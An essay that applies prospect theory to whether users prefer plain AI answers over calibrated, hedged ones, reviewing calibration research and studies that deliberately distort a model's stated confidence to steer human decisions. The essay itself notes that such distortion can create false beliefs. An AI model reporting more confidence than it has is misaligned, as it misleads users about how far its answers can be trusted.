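# The certainty effect and whether users prefer confident AI answers to calibrated ones

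## The certainty effect, the reflection effect and calibration

The certainty effect is the tendency to give extra weight to an outcome regarded as certain, compared with one regarded as probable. The question is whether this explains why users of AI systems might prefer a plain answer, which expresses no doubt, to a hedged answer, which expresses doubt in words or as a number.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, named the certainty effect and built a theory of risky choice around it. They were challenging expected utility theory, then the standard account of rational choice under risk. In expected utility theory, a person assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the largest total. An 80% chance of a prize therefore counts exactly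 four-fifths as much as the prize for sure, and certainty gets no extra weight.

### The choices between gains

Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university faculty hypothetical choices on paper, with amounts in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. In Problem 3, 95 people chose between an 80% chance of winning 4,000 and a sure 3,000. The gamble was worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of them took the sure 3,000. In Problem 4, the options were a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, and 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

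Either choice is reasonable by itself. To see why expected utility cannot allow both, write u for utility and set u(0) = 0:

Problem 3: u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000), so u(3,000) / u(4,000) > 0.80

Problem 4: 0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), so u(3,000) / u(4,000) < 0.80

No utilities satisfy both lines, however cautious the person is. Problem 4 is Problem 3 with both chances cut to a quarter, from 100% to 25% and from 80% to 20%. Under expected utility, cutting both chances by the same proportion doesn't change which option a person prefers. In practice, the cut reduced the appeal of the previously certain option far more than that of the other, and over half the respondents violated the theory in this way.

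Even a small loss of certainty can change people's choices. In a variation on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, 72 people chose between a sure 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The sure amount was chosen by 82%. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a 34% chance of 2,400 against a 33% chance of 2,500. This time, 83% chose the gamble on 2,500. Most people avoided an extra one-point risk of getting nothing when the other option was certain, but accepted it when both options were risky.

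The effect also appeared with prizes other than money. Most people (78%) preferred a sure one-week tour of England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances were cut to 10% for the one-week tour and 5% for the three-week tour, 67% preferred the longer one.

### The same choices with losses

Kahneman and Tversky then replaced the gains in Problems 3 and 4 with losses of the same size.

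| Choice | Chose the 4,000 option | Chose the 3,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| Win 4,000 at 80%, or win 3,000 for sure | 20% | 80% |
| Win 4,000 at 20%, or win 3,000 at 25% | 65% | 35% |
| Lose 4,000 at 80%, or lose 3,000 for sure | 92% | 8% |
| Lose 4,000 at 20%, or lose 3,000 at 25% | 42% | 58% |

In both pairs, the majority's risk preference reverses when losses of the same size replace gains. This reversal is called the reflection effect.

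This result counts against the popular summary that people like certainty. Anyone who likes certainty for its own sake, or dislikes variability, should choose the sure loss of 3,000, because it is smaller than the gamble's expected loss of 3,200 and does not vary. Only 8% of participants chose it. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that their data were "incompatible with the notion that certainty is generally desirable". On their reading, certainty makes gains more desirable and losses more aversive, so whether people want the certain option depends on whether it is a gain or a loss.

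Kahneman and Tversky did not mark the 58% in the bottom row as statistically significant, and with 95 people it is hard to distinguish from an even split. But their argument depends only on the change between the two loss problems. The share choosing to risk the 4,000 loss fell from 92% to 42% once the smaller loss was no longer certain. If people simply enjoyed gambling with losses, the share should have stayed high.

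### The value function and the reference point

Prospect theory changes both ingredients of the expected utility sum. For an option that yields x with probability p and otherwise nothing, its overall value is

V = w(p) × v(x)

The value function v gives the subjective worth of the outcome. The weighting function w turns the stated probability into a decision weight, which is the probability's impact on the choice.

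The value function applies to gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than to total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine that they had received 1,000 and to choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. Of these, 84% chose the sure 500. A separate group of 68 imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% of them gambled. Both groups were choosing between the same final sums, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

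The reference point is usually what a person has now, but it can also be what they expected to have, which is why an unexpected tax deduction feels like a loss rather than a smaller gain. A change in expectations can therefore turn a gain into a loss, and so lead people to avoid a certain outcome they would otherwise have preferred. The way a choice is described can also affect how certain an outcome seems, since people sometimes ignore an earlier condition that the outcome depends on (pseudocertainty).

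The value function flattens out in both directions. A second hundred pounds won adds less pleasure than the first, and a second hundred lost adds less pain. It is also steeper for losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this shape:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

A loss thus counts a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

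### The weighting function

For the decision weights, Tversky and Kahneman used a formula with a single free parameter, g:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

With g = 1 the weight equals the probability. They estimated g from the choices of 25 graduate students, each of whom compared gambles with sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The median was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives these weights:

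| Stated probability | Decision weight for a gain | Decision weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.607 | 0.669 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Raising the probability of a gain from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.088 to its decision weight, while the ten times larger increase from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.105.

These numbers reproduce the majority choice in all four rows of the 1979 table. If the subjective worth of 4,000 is set to 1, 3,000 is worth 0.776. Among gains, a sure 3,000 (0.776) is worth more than an 80% chance of 4,000 (0.607), but a 25% chance of 3,000 (0.226) is worth less than a 20% chance of 4,000 (0.261). For losses, the figures measure how bad each option is, so the smaller one is better. An 80% risk of losing 4,000 (0.669) is better than a sure loss of 3,000 (0.776), but a 20% risk of losing 4,000 (0.257) is worse than a 25% risk of losing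 3,000 (0.228).

The 0.99 row is less reliable than the others, because Tversky and Kahneman vouched for the formula only between 0.05 and 0.95. The median student valued a 95% chance of $100 at $78, close to the $77 or so that the fitted functions imply. For a 99% chance of $200, the median was $188, while the functions imply about $180. So at 99%, the missing percentage point lowered the median valuation less than the formula predicts. Kahneman and Tversky had already warned in 1979 that people either exaggerate the difference between very probable and certain or ignore it.

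By contrast, people overweight small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found that for chances of 10% or less, their students mostly gambled on gains and mostly avoided gambles on losses, like someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance. For chances of 50% or more, 88% of choices between gains were risk-averse and 87% of choices between losses were risk-seeking. The finding that people avoid a sure loss therefore applies to fairly probable losses. Attitudes to gains and losses also differ slightly in strength. By the fitted functions, a sure gain of $100 is as good as a 71% chance of $200, while a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200.

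A decision weight measures how much a probability counts in a choice, which can differ from how likely someone believes the outcome is. On the 1992 estimates, someone who is quite sure that a coin is fair still gives a prize that depends on the toss a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.5. A user could likewise fully accept that an answer has an 80% chance of being right and still let it count for less than 80%. The certainty effect does not explain why a user might disbelieve the 80% itself.

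### Calibration

In these experiments the stated probabilities were true by construction. An AI model's expressed confidence may not match its accuracy, and calibration is how closely the two match. If a model labels each of ten answers "80% sure", its confidence matches its accuracy when eight are right. The model is overconfident if only six are right and underconfident if all ten are.

Ten answers are too few to judge whether a model is calibrated, though. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers with 80% confidence would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. Researchers therefore collect many answers, group them by expressed confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that the usual summary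 of these gaps is the expected calibration error.

A calibrated confidence score can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user with ten of its answers, about four of them wrong, can't tell which to check. The model lacks discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

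For factual questions, Yona and colleagues found values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in the literature, including studies of older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. They also simulated a model with a value of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To bring its errors down to 5% by declining to answer, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Losing so many correct answers is their main reason for wanting models to express doubt instead of answering only when sure.

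Recent models can be overconfident or underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), an audit from the company Toryx, compared accuracy with stated confidence on a chart-reading quiz. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged a confidence of 97.8 out of 100 and got 84.3% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 89.3 and got 97.1% right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol came close to matching, with an average of 97.9 and 97.1% right. This is a rough check, because the quiz had only 34 questions, each in three variants, and matching averages can hide overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others, but it is enough to show that not all models are overconfident.

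### Internal and expressed confidence

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and it computes a probability for every candidate token at each step. Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate the model's internal confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they use the probability of the chosen letter. For an open question, they can ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability of "true", or ask the question many times and count how often the answers agree. Steyvers and Peters report that estimates from token probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than the confidence that models state in words.

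Users normally see only a model's words, not its internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) gives a made-up example in which the model's internal confidence in its answer is 0.46, but a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

Calibration compares a model's expressed confidence with its accuracy, while "faithful calibration", a term explained in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), compares it with the model's internal confidence. A model that is internally 90% confident, expresses 90% confidence and is right half the time is faithful but badly calibrated. Liu and colleagues conclude that frontier models largely fail at faithfulness too, although some prompting and training methods improve it.

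Faithfulness is hard even to measure, because estimates of a model's internal confidence disagree. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored how decisively several models worded their reasoning steps, then estimated internal confidence in three ways. On competition mathematics, a small DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 0.83 for decisiveness. Its estimated internal confidence was 0.91 from token probabilities, 0.76 from the network's hidden states and 0.73 from repeated sampling. The wording was therefore too cautious by the first estimate and too bold by the other two.

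There is some evidence that models contain useful information about their accuracy that isn't reflected in the confidence they state. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked in three small open models for the direction in the network's activations that tracks how often the model answers correctly, and for the direction that tracks its stated confidence. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). These models have only seven or eight billion parameters and are well behind the current frontier, so the result may not carry over to stronger models. Where it does hold, a poor "80% sure" is a fault in how the model reports its confidence, and developers could improve the number without teaching the model new facts.

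## Writing an AI answer as a gamble and deriving what the theory predicts

Prospect theory describes choices between options with known outcomes and stated probabilities, but an AI answer usually has neither. To apply the theory to a chat, a researcher has to specify what the user can gain or lose, the alternatives, the reference point and the probability that the answer is right. A well-designed task can fix the outcomes and alternatives, and its wording can influence the reference point. The researcher has to assume the probability, because it depends on how the user interprets the answer.

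### From an answer to a gamble

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) expressed the outcomes as points in a trivia game. Participants saw a question about a country's capital and an AI agent's answer, then either relied on the answer or chose to look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. A participant who only wants the most points on average should rely on any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right.

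Prospect theory predicts much more caution. When an option can bring either a gain or a loss, its value is the sum of two weighted parts:

V = w(p) × v(1) + w(1 − p) × v(−1)

The first weight comes from the curve for gains and the second from the curve for losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, relying on an answer with a 75% chance of being right is worth 0.568 − 0.660 = −0.09, so the user should look it up. At 80%, relying is worth 0.607 − 0.578 = 0.03. The break-even point is about 79%.

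Almost all of this caution comes from loss aversion, the factor of 2.25 applied to losses. Without it, the break-even point would be about 53%. The students behind these estimates were just as wary of simple bets. The median student accepted an even chance of losing $100 only if the possible win was about $202. So the certainty effect need not be involved when a user looks up an answer labelled "70% sure".

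Whether a preference for confident answers shows a certainty effect also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a user compares two versions of the same answer, one plain and one with "90% sure" attached, and takes both at face value. The user is then choosing between a certain benefit and a 90% chance of the same benefit. The certain benefit is also the better choice under expected utility theory, so preferring it is no evidence of a certainty effect. The effect shows only when people give up some benefit to get certainty, then stop doing so once both options are uncertain.

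The alternatives also have to be things the user can choose. Someone who reads "you owe $80" from one model and "you probably owe $100" from another can choose which answer to believe, but can't choose how much they owe. Prospect theory applies more directly when the answers describe actions, such as two ways of dealing with the bill.

The natural reference point is the user's position before asking, which makes a useful answer a gain. But people don't always adjust to their present position. Kahneman and Tversky describe someone who has just lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now take a sure 1,000 or an even chance of winning 2,000. Someone who hasn't adjusted to the loss sees a choice between a sure loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000, which makes the gamble more attractive. A user who has lost an afternoon's work to a software bug and asks a model how to recover it may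 be in the same situation.

The remaining part of the gamble is the probability, which Kahneman and Tversky's questionnaires stated as a number. Users of AI systems rarely get such a number, because the systems mostly express uncertainty in words, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

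Users also adjust their estimates for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of explanations from older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. People thought an answer more likely to be right when it began "I am sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers testing prospect theory therefore have to ask users for their estimates, because they can't infer them from the wording or the model's accuracy.

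### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an AI model how to reduce a tax bill, and the model describes two methods. One saves $80 for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving $100 and otherwise saves nothing, so it saves $90 on average. For now, suppose that the user believes all of this. On the 1992 estimates, the subjective worth of the two amounts is

v(80) = 80^0.88 = 47.28

v(100) = 100^0.88 = 57.54

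The sure $80 keeps its full worth of 47.3. A 90% chance has a decision weight of 0.712, so the other method is worth 0.712 × 57.54 = 41.0. The theory therefore predicts that the user will take the sure $80, even though it saves $10 less on average.

If only one in four taxpayers qualifies for either method, both probabilities fall to a quarter of their earlier values, and the choice is between a 25% chance of saving $80 and a 22.5% chance of saving $100. The decision weights are 0.291 and 0.276. The second is only 5% lower than the first, whereas the weight for a 90% chance was 29% lower than the weight for certainty, so the $100 method is now worth more.

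The loss version replaces the savings with penalties. The user can pay $80 for certain or contest the charge, with a 90% chance of paying $100 and a 10% chance of paying nothing. The table gives the values of all four choices, with losses multiplied by 2.25.

| Choice | Value of the $80 option | Value of the $100 option | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save $80 for sure, or $100 at 90% | 47.3 | 41.0 | Sure $80 |
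| Save $80 at 25%, or $100 at 22.5% | 13.7 | 15.9 | Chance of $100 |
| Pay $80 for sure, or $100 at 90% | −106.4 | −100.3 | Risk of $100 |
| Pay $80 at 25%, or $100 at 22.5% | −31.2 | −35.7 | Risk of $80 |

The preference in the top row flips when both savings become unlikely, and also when the savings become penalties. In the third row, the user turns down the certain option even though it is $10 cheaper on average.

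Both flips depend on the decision weights. If people weighted each outcome by its probability, the 90% chance of saving $100 would have a value of 51.8, and they would prefer it to the sure $80. They would also prefer the sure penalty of $80 to the 90% risk of paying $100. The value function curves too little to change either result.

The theory predicts only a slight preference for the risky penalty. In Tversky and Kahneman's data, the median student treated a 90% risk of losing $50 as equivalent to a sure loss of $39, or 78% of the full amount, so a sure loss of 80% is only slightly worse than the gamble. For a 90% chance of winning $50, the median was $37, or 74%, so a sure gain of 80% is better than the gamble by a wider margin. An experimenter could raise the smaller amount from $80 to $85, which would make the loss result clearer and preserve both flips.

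The same data give another reason to doubt that some people have a general taste for certainty. Students who were more cautious than others about likely gains tended to be slightly bolder about likely losses, with an average correlation of −0.18. A general taste for certainty would have made the same students cautious about both.

### A plain answer is not a sure gain

The example assumed that the user could really have $80 for certain. In a chat, the user has only a statement that the method will save $80, and deleting a hedge doesn't make that statement more likely to be true. A plain answer presents the saving as certain when it may not be, unlike the sure 3,000 in Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

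A model's confidence is not a reliable substitute either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercially available models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so confident answers are least trustworthy on the tasks where users are most likely to need help.

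The certainty effect therefore applies only if the user regards the plain answer as certain, and even slight doubt removes it. Suppose the user thinks there is a 95% chance that the $80 method works as described, and still accepts the 90% for the $100 method. The value of the $80 method falls from 47.3 to 37.5, below the $100 method's 41.0, so the theory now predicts that the user will prefer the hedged option instead.

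Users seem to read plain answers as confident, though not necessarily as certain. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the openings of answers. The participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. But they didn't have to be certain to rely on an answer, because under the points scheme described above, even a loss-averse player should rely on one that is 80% likely to be right.

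There is also some evidence that users keep a little doubt. In the user study *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with a language model's help and rated their confidence in the answers they submitted. In the baseline condition, which had none of the uncertainty displays being tested, the average rating was 4.25 out of 5. This measures people's confidence in their own final answers, and many of the individual ratings may have been 5. Still, the average fits poorly with the idea that users generally treat a model's answers as certain.

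### Ignoring whether the model is right

A user can also behave as if an answer were certain without believing that it is. Kahneman and Tversky showed how in their Problem 10, a game with two stages. The first stage has a 75% chance of ending the game with no prize. Before the game starts, players must choose whether to take a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000 if they reach the second stage.

Across both stages, the options are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Most people had preferred the 4,000 when they saw the options in that form, but in the two-stage version, 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000. They apparently ignored the first stage, because it was the same whichever option they picked, and treated the 3,000 as certain. Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect, the tendency to disregard what the options have in common.

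Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, named the result pseudocertainty and repeated the test with real money for one participant in ten. In one group, 78% chose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45. A second group had the same choice, but players first had to survive a stage with a 75% chance of elimination, and 74% chose the $30. A third group saw the overall chances, 25% for the $30 and 20% for the $45, and only 42% chose the $30. The second and third groups had identical options, so the difference came from the description alone.

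In a chat, the first stage is whether the model is right. If there is a 25% chance that the model has misread the tax rules, in which case neither of the two tax methods saves anything, the real choice is between a 75% chance of $80, worth 26.9, and a 67.5% chance of $100, worth 29.8. A user who takes the model's possible error into account should choose the $100 method. A user who ignores it compares 47.3 with 41.0, the values without that risk, and chooses the $80 method. This user may still know that models make mistakes.

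Pseudocertainty is therefore a better explanation than the certainty effect, since it doesn't require the user to believe that a plain answer is infallible. Kahneman and Tversky describe a close parallel outside AI, in which an investor chooses between a fixed return and a share of the earnings, and both depend on the venture succeeding. They expected the fixed return to seem more attractive than it should, because it is certain if the venture succeeds.

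But pseudocertainty explains choices among a model's suggestions much better than the decision whether to trust the model in the first place. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people ignore a first stage when some event would make all the options turn out the same and the stated probabilities apply only if that event doesn't happen. A choice between two methods from one model's answer can meet both conditions. The choice between relying on an answer and looking it up does not, because a wrong answer hurts only the user who relies on it. Nor does a choice between two rival answers to a factual question, since one may be right when the other is wrong.

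People may ignore the first stage even when they are told about it. Everyone who answered Problem 10 had read that the game would probably end early. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is similar, because it applies equally to every suggestion in the answer. Users should give the doubt more weight if each option includes it, as in "a 75% chance of saving $80" and "a 67.5% chance of saving $100".

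Conversely, a partial guarantee can seem more valuable than it is. Tversky and Kahneman cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when it gave full protection against one of two equally common virus strains than when it worked in half of all cases. By analogy, users might prefer an answer with one part fully checked to an answer with the same overall risk of error spread across all its parts.

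Pseudocertainty, a certainty that exists only in how a problem is described, makes gains more attractive but losses less acceptable, just as real certainty does. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, an epidemic threatened lives only if a particular virus was the carrier, which had a 10% probability. If it was, one programme would lose 75 lives for certain and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. People disliked the sure loss more, as they did when the virus was definitely present. When they saw the overall risks instead, a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100, they preferred the smaller loss.

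### Testable predictions

Applied to AI answers, the theory makes these predictions:

1. Most users should choose a method that a model describes as certain to save $85 over one with a 90% chance of saving $100. They should switch to the $100 method when the chances are 25% and 22.5%.
2. With penalties of the same size, the first preference should reverse. Most users should reject the certain $85 penalty and accept a 90% risk of paying $100. If users just like confident answers, they should choose the certain option in both cases.
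3. Among gains, replacing "90%" with a plain statement should raise an option's appeal by more than replacing "80%" with "90%". On the 1992 estimates, the decision weight rises nearly three times as much in the first case.
4. The preference for the plain $85 option should disappear among users who consciously put its chance of success at 95% or less and count that doubt when they choose.
5. A general warning that the model may be wrong should have little effect on which of its suggestions users choose. Including the same doubt in the probability of each suggestion should move them towards the larger, riskier saving, and towards the smaller loss when the suggestions involve penalties.

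## Testing the theory on an AI system's stated confidence

The studies most relevant to these predictions test whether people respond to an AI system's stated accuracy or confidence as the weighting function describes. If so, people should give too little weight to high figures and too much to low ones.

In *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions*, Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to interfaces that offer suggestions or correct a user's input. The theory predicts that people will underuse accurate assistance and overuse inaccurate assistance, and data from an earlier study fitted both predictions.

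Prospect theory can explain this pattern, but when a system states its accuracy, ordinary doubt about the figure can explain it too. Suppose a user expects AI systems to be right about 60% of the time and averages that expectation with whatever figure the system states. The user then treats a stated 90% as 75% and a stated 30% as 45%. This user adjusts high figures down and low figures up without giving certainty any special treatment. Only an extra jump in weight between a figure just below 100% and 100% itself would point to a certainty effect.

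### A correction that inverts the weighting function

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) turned the theory into a method for reporting probabilities. If people act on a stated 91% as though it were 80%, a system could report a true 80% as 91%. The method first calibrates the model's probability, then uses the inverse of the weighting function to find the stated probability whose decision weight equals the calibrated one. The paper used 0.71 for the function's parameter, g, an estimate for people in the United States from an international survey.

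With that value, the weighting function gives

w(0.80) = 0.682

w(0.91) = 0.801

So a stated 80% gets a weight of only 0.68, and the system has to state about 91% to get a weight of 0.80.

The weighting function has no simple inverse, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation:

w⁻¹(p) ≈ p^(1/g) / (p^(1/g) + (1 − p)^(1/g))^(1/g)

For a true probability of 80%, the numerator is 0.730 and the denominator is 0.774, so the formula as printed gives 0.943, or about 94%. This is three points higher than exact inversion gives. A stated 94% has a decision weight of 0.85, so the correction overshoots the intended 0.80.

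| True probability | Reported after exact inversion | Reported by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| 90% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 99.0% | 100.7% |

Nizri and colleagues put the average error of the approximation at just under one percentage point. But most of the error occurs at high probabilities, and above about 91% the formula gives values of more than 100%. If the experiments used the formula as printed, a forecast with a true probability of 90% would have looked almost certain.

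The correction also depends heavily on g. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 0.61 for gains, a system that inverted the weighting function exactly would state 95% when the true probability is 80%.

### The rain and loan experiments

Nizri and colleagues tested the correction on two tasks with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In the first, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. Each saw 20 rain forecasts from a neural network trained on Australian weather records and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. After each rating, they learned whether it had rained, recalled the forecast and the outcome, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

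In the second task, 175 people played bank loan officers. They read about a borrower and a loan, rated how likely they were to approve it, then saw the model's estimate of the probability of repayment and could revise their rating. Afterwards, they learned whether the borrower had repaid.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the probabilities:

- The network's raw output.
- The output after calibration.
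- The calibrated output with the prospect theory correction.
- The raw output with the same correction.
- A control with probabilities like those in the calibrated and corrected version, but with outcomes drawn at random.

For each participant, Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the forecasts and the ratings, then averaged these correlations within each version. Calibration alone barely changed the average correlation, which rose marginally for rain and fell slightly for loans. The calibrated and corrected version had the highest average correlation in both tasks, and for rain it was significantly higher than in each of the other four.

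The loan results were less clear. The calibrated and corrected version did significantly better than the raw, calibrated-only and random versions, but not significantly better than the corrected raw version. Yet correcting the raw output had improved it only negligibly. The correction therefore worked on both raw and calibrated output for rain, but for loans it clearly helped only when the output had been calibrated first.

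The random version got the lowest trust ratings, and ratings for the other four did not differ significantly. People apparently acted more in line with the corrected forecasts without saying they trusted them more.

The small effect of calibration alone is less surprising because the raw networks were already fairly well calibrated. Their expected calibration error was about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration cut both to under 1. With 20 forecasts each, participants had little chance of noticing the improvement.

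### Correlation and the quality of decisions

The correction may have raised the correlation simply by spreading the forecasts out. Exact inversion turns 20% and 80% into about 14% and 91%, which widens the gap between them from 60 points to 77. If people's ratings contain a fixed amount of random variation, a wider range of forecasts will produce a stronger correlation, whether or not people weight probabilities as prospect theory describes.

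The random version is only a partial check on this. Its forecasts were similarly spread out but had a lower correlation, so spread alone is not enough. But its participants also saw repeatedly that the forecasts were worthless. A better control would keep the real outcomes and spread the forecasts just as widely, using a curve unrelated to prospect theory.

Even a real increase in correlation need not mean better decisions, as the bonus in the loan task shows. Participants who gave a loan the top rating of 5 gained $0.10 if the borrower repaid and lost $0.10 if not. A rating of 4 put $0.05 at stake. Ratings of 1 and 2 were bets against repayment, with stakes of $0.10 and $0.05 respectively, and a 3 earned nothing. Participants would earn the most on average by giving a 5 whenever repayment was more likely than not and a 1 whenever it was less likely.

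| Chance of repayment | Rating in step with the forecast | Expected bonus | Most profitable rating | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | $0.08 | 1 | $0.08 |
| 30% | 2 | $0.02 | 1 | $0.04 |
| 50% | 3 | $0.00 | 3 | $0.00 |
| 70% | 4 | $0.02 | 5 | $0.04 |
| 90% | 5 | $0.08 | 5 | $0.08 |

Ratings that track the forecasts exactly have a correlation of 1 and an expected bonus of $0.20, while the most profitable ratings have a correlation of 0.95 and an expected bonus of $0.24. The bonuses would have measured decision quality directly, but Nizri and colleagues report only the overall average of $0.31, so it is unclear whether the correction helped anyone earn more.

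Exact inversion could also have cost some people money, because it raises the displayed chance of repayment from 48% to 53%. A participant who takes that figure at face value will approve a loan that is more likely to fail than to succeed.

Neither task offered a choice between a certain option and a probable one, so the experiments do not test the certainty effect. They also do not test the reflection effect, because neither task had matched versions for gains and losses. They do provide some evidence about how people respond to probabilities in general.

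### Decision weights and beliefs

The correction equates a decision weight with a perceived probability, but in Kahneman and Tversky's theory the weight can differ from what a person believes. With g at 0.71, a prize for heads on a fair coin toss has a decision weight of 0.46. Raising the weight to 0.50 would require telling the person that the coin lands heads 56% of the time. Someone who already knew the coin was fair would then have a false belief about it, though their decision weight would match the true probability.

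Changing one probability can't correct every weight either. Approving a loan brings a gain if the borrower repays and a loss if they default. If g is 0.71 for gains and losses, reporting the chance of repayment as 91% instead of 80% gives repayment the intended weight of 0.80, but it gives default a weight of 0.155 instead of 0.20. The ratio of the two weights is then more than five to one, while the true odds of repayment are four to one.

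*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides some direct evidence about what people believe when an AI states its confidence. Li and Steyvers showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out at once. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

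Li and Steyvers then fitted a model in which the log-odds of a participant's belief (the logarithm of the odds that the AI is right) are a straight-line function of the log-odds of the stated confidence:

log-odds of belief = a + s × log-odds of stated confidence

At the start of the experiment, a averaged 0.60 and s averaged 0.69. A stated confidence of 80% has log-odds of 1.386, so the log-odds of belief are 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.386 = 1.557, which corresponds to a belief of 83%.

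| Stated confidence | Belief from the average starting values | Decision weight with g = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 83% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 89% | 0.79 |

On these estimates, people new to an AI interpret its high confidence figures roughly correctly but greatly overestimate its accuracy when the figure is low. If the AI had a true 80% chance of being right but displayed 91%, someone with the average starting values would put the chance at 90%. The correction would therefore create an error in a belief that had been almost accurate.

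These belief figures may be too high. In the model, a participant who thinks the AI is 83% likely to be right is assumed to answer "correct" 83% of the time. But someone who always picks the likelier answer would say "correct" every time, even with a much weaker belief. People also differed widely in how much the stated figure affected them at first. Still, the estimates don't support the idea that people hear 80% and believe 68%.

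A value of g estimated from gambles may not apply to an AI system's stated confidence. Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1992 that people's willingness to bet depends on the source of the uncertainty as well as its degree. A user may treat an 80% chance differently depending on whether it comes from a lottery, a chatbot or a weather forecaster.

### Reporting more confidence than the model has

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made a case for overstating confidence that does not depend on prospect theory. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, they found that exaggerated advice led people to more accurate answers. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm and guessed people's incomes from census data. They answered each question by moving a slider, saw advice on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice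 was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated.

In the first round of data, people changed their answers only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model how people respond to advice, then searched for the distortion of the advice's stated confidence that would most improve people's final answers. The distortion multiplies the log-odds of the favoured answer by one number and adds another. If both numbers are 1, for example, advice with 60% confidence appears as 80%, and all advice appears with at least 73%.

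New participants saw either the original advice or the more confident version, and their accuracy improved more with the confident version on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up in the United Kingdom, the gain was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant in the combined American and British data.

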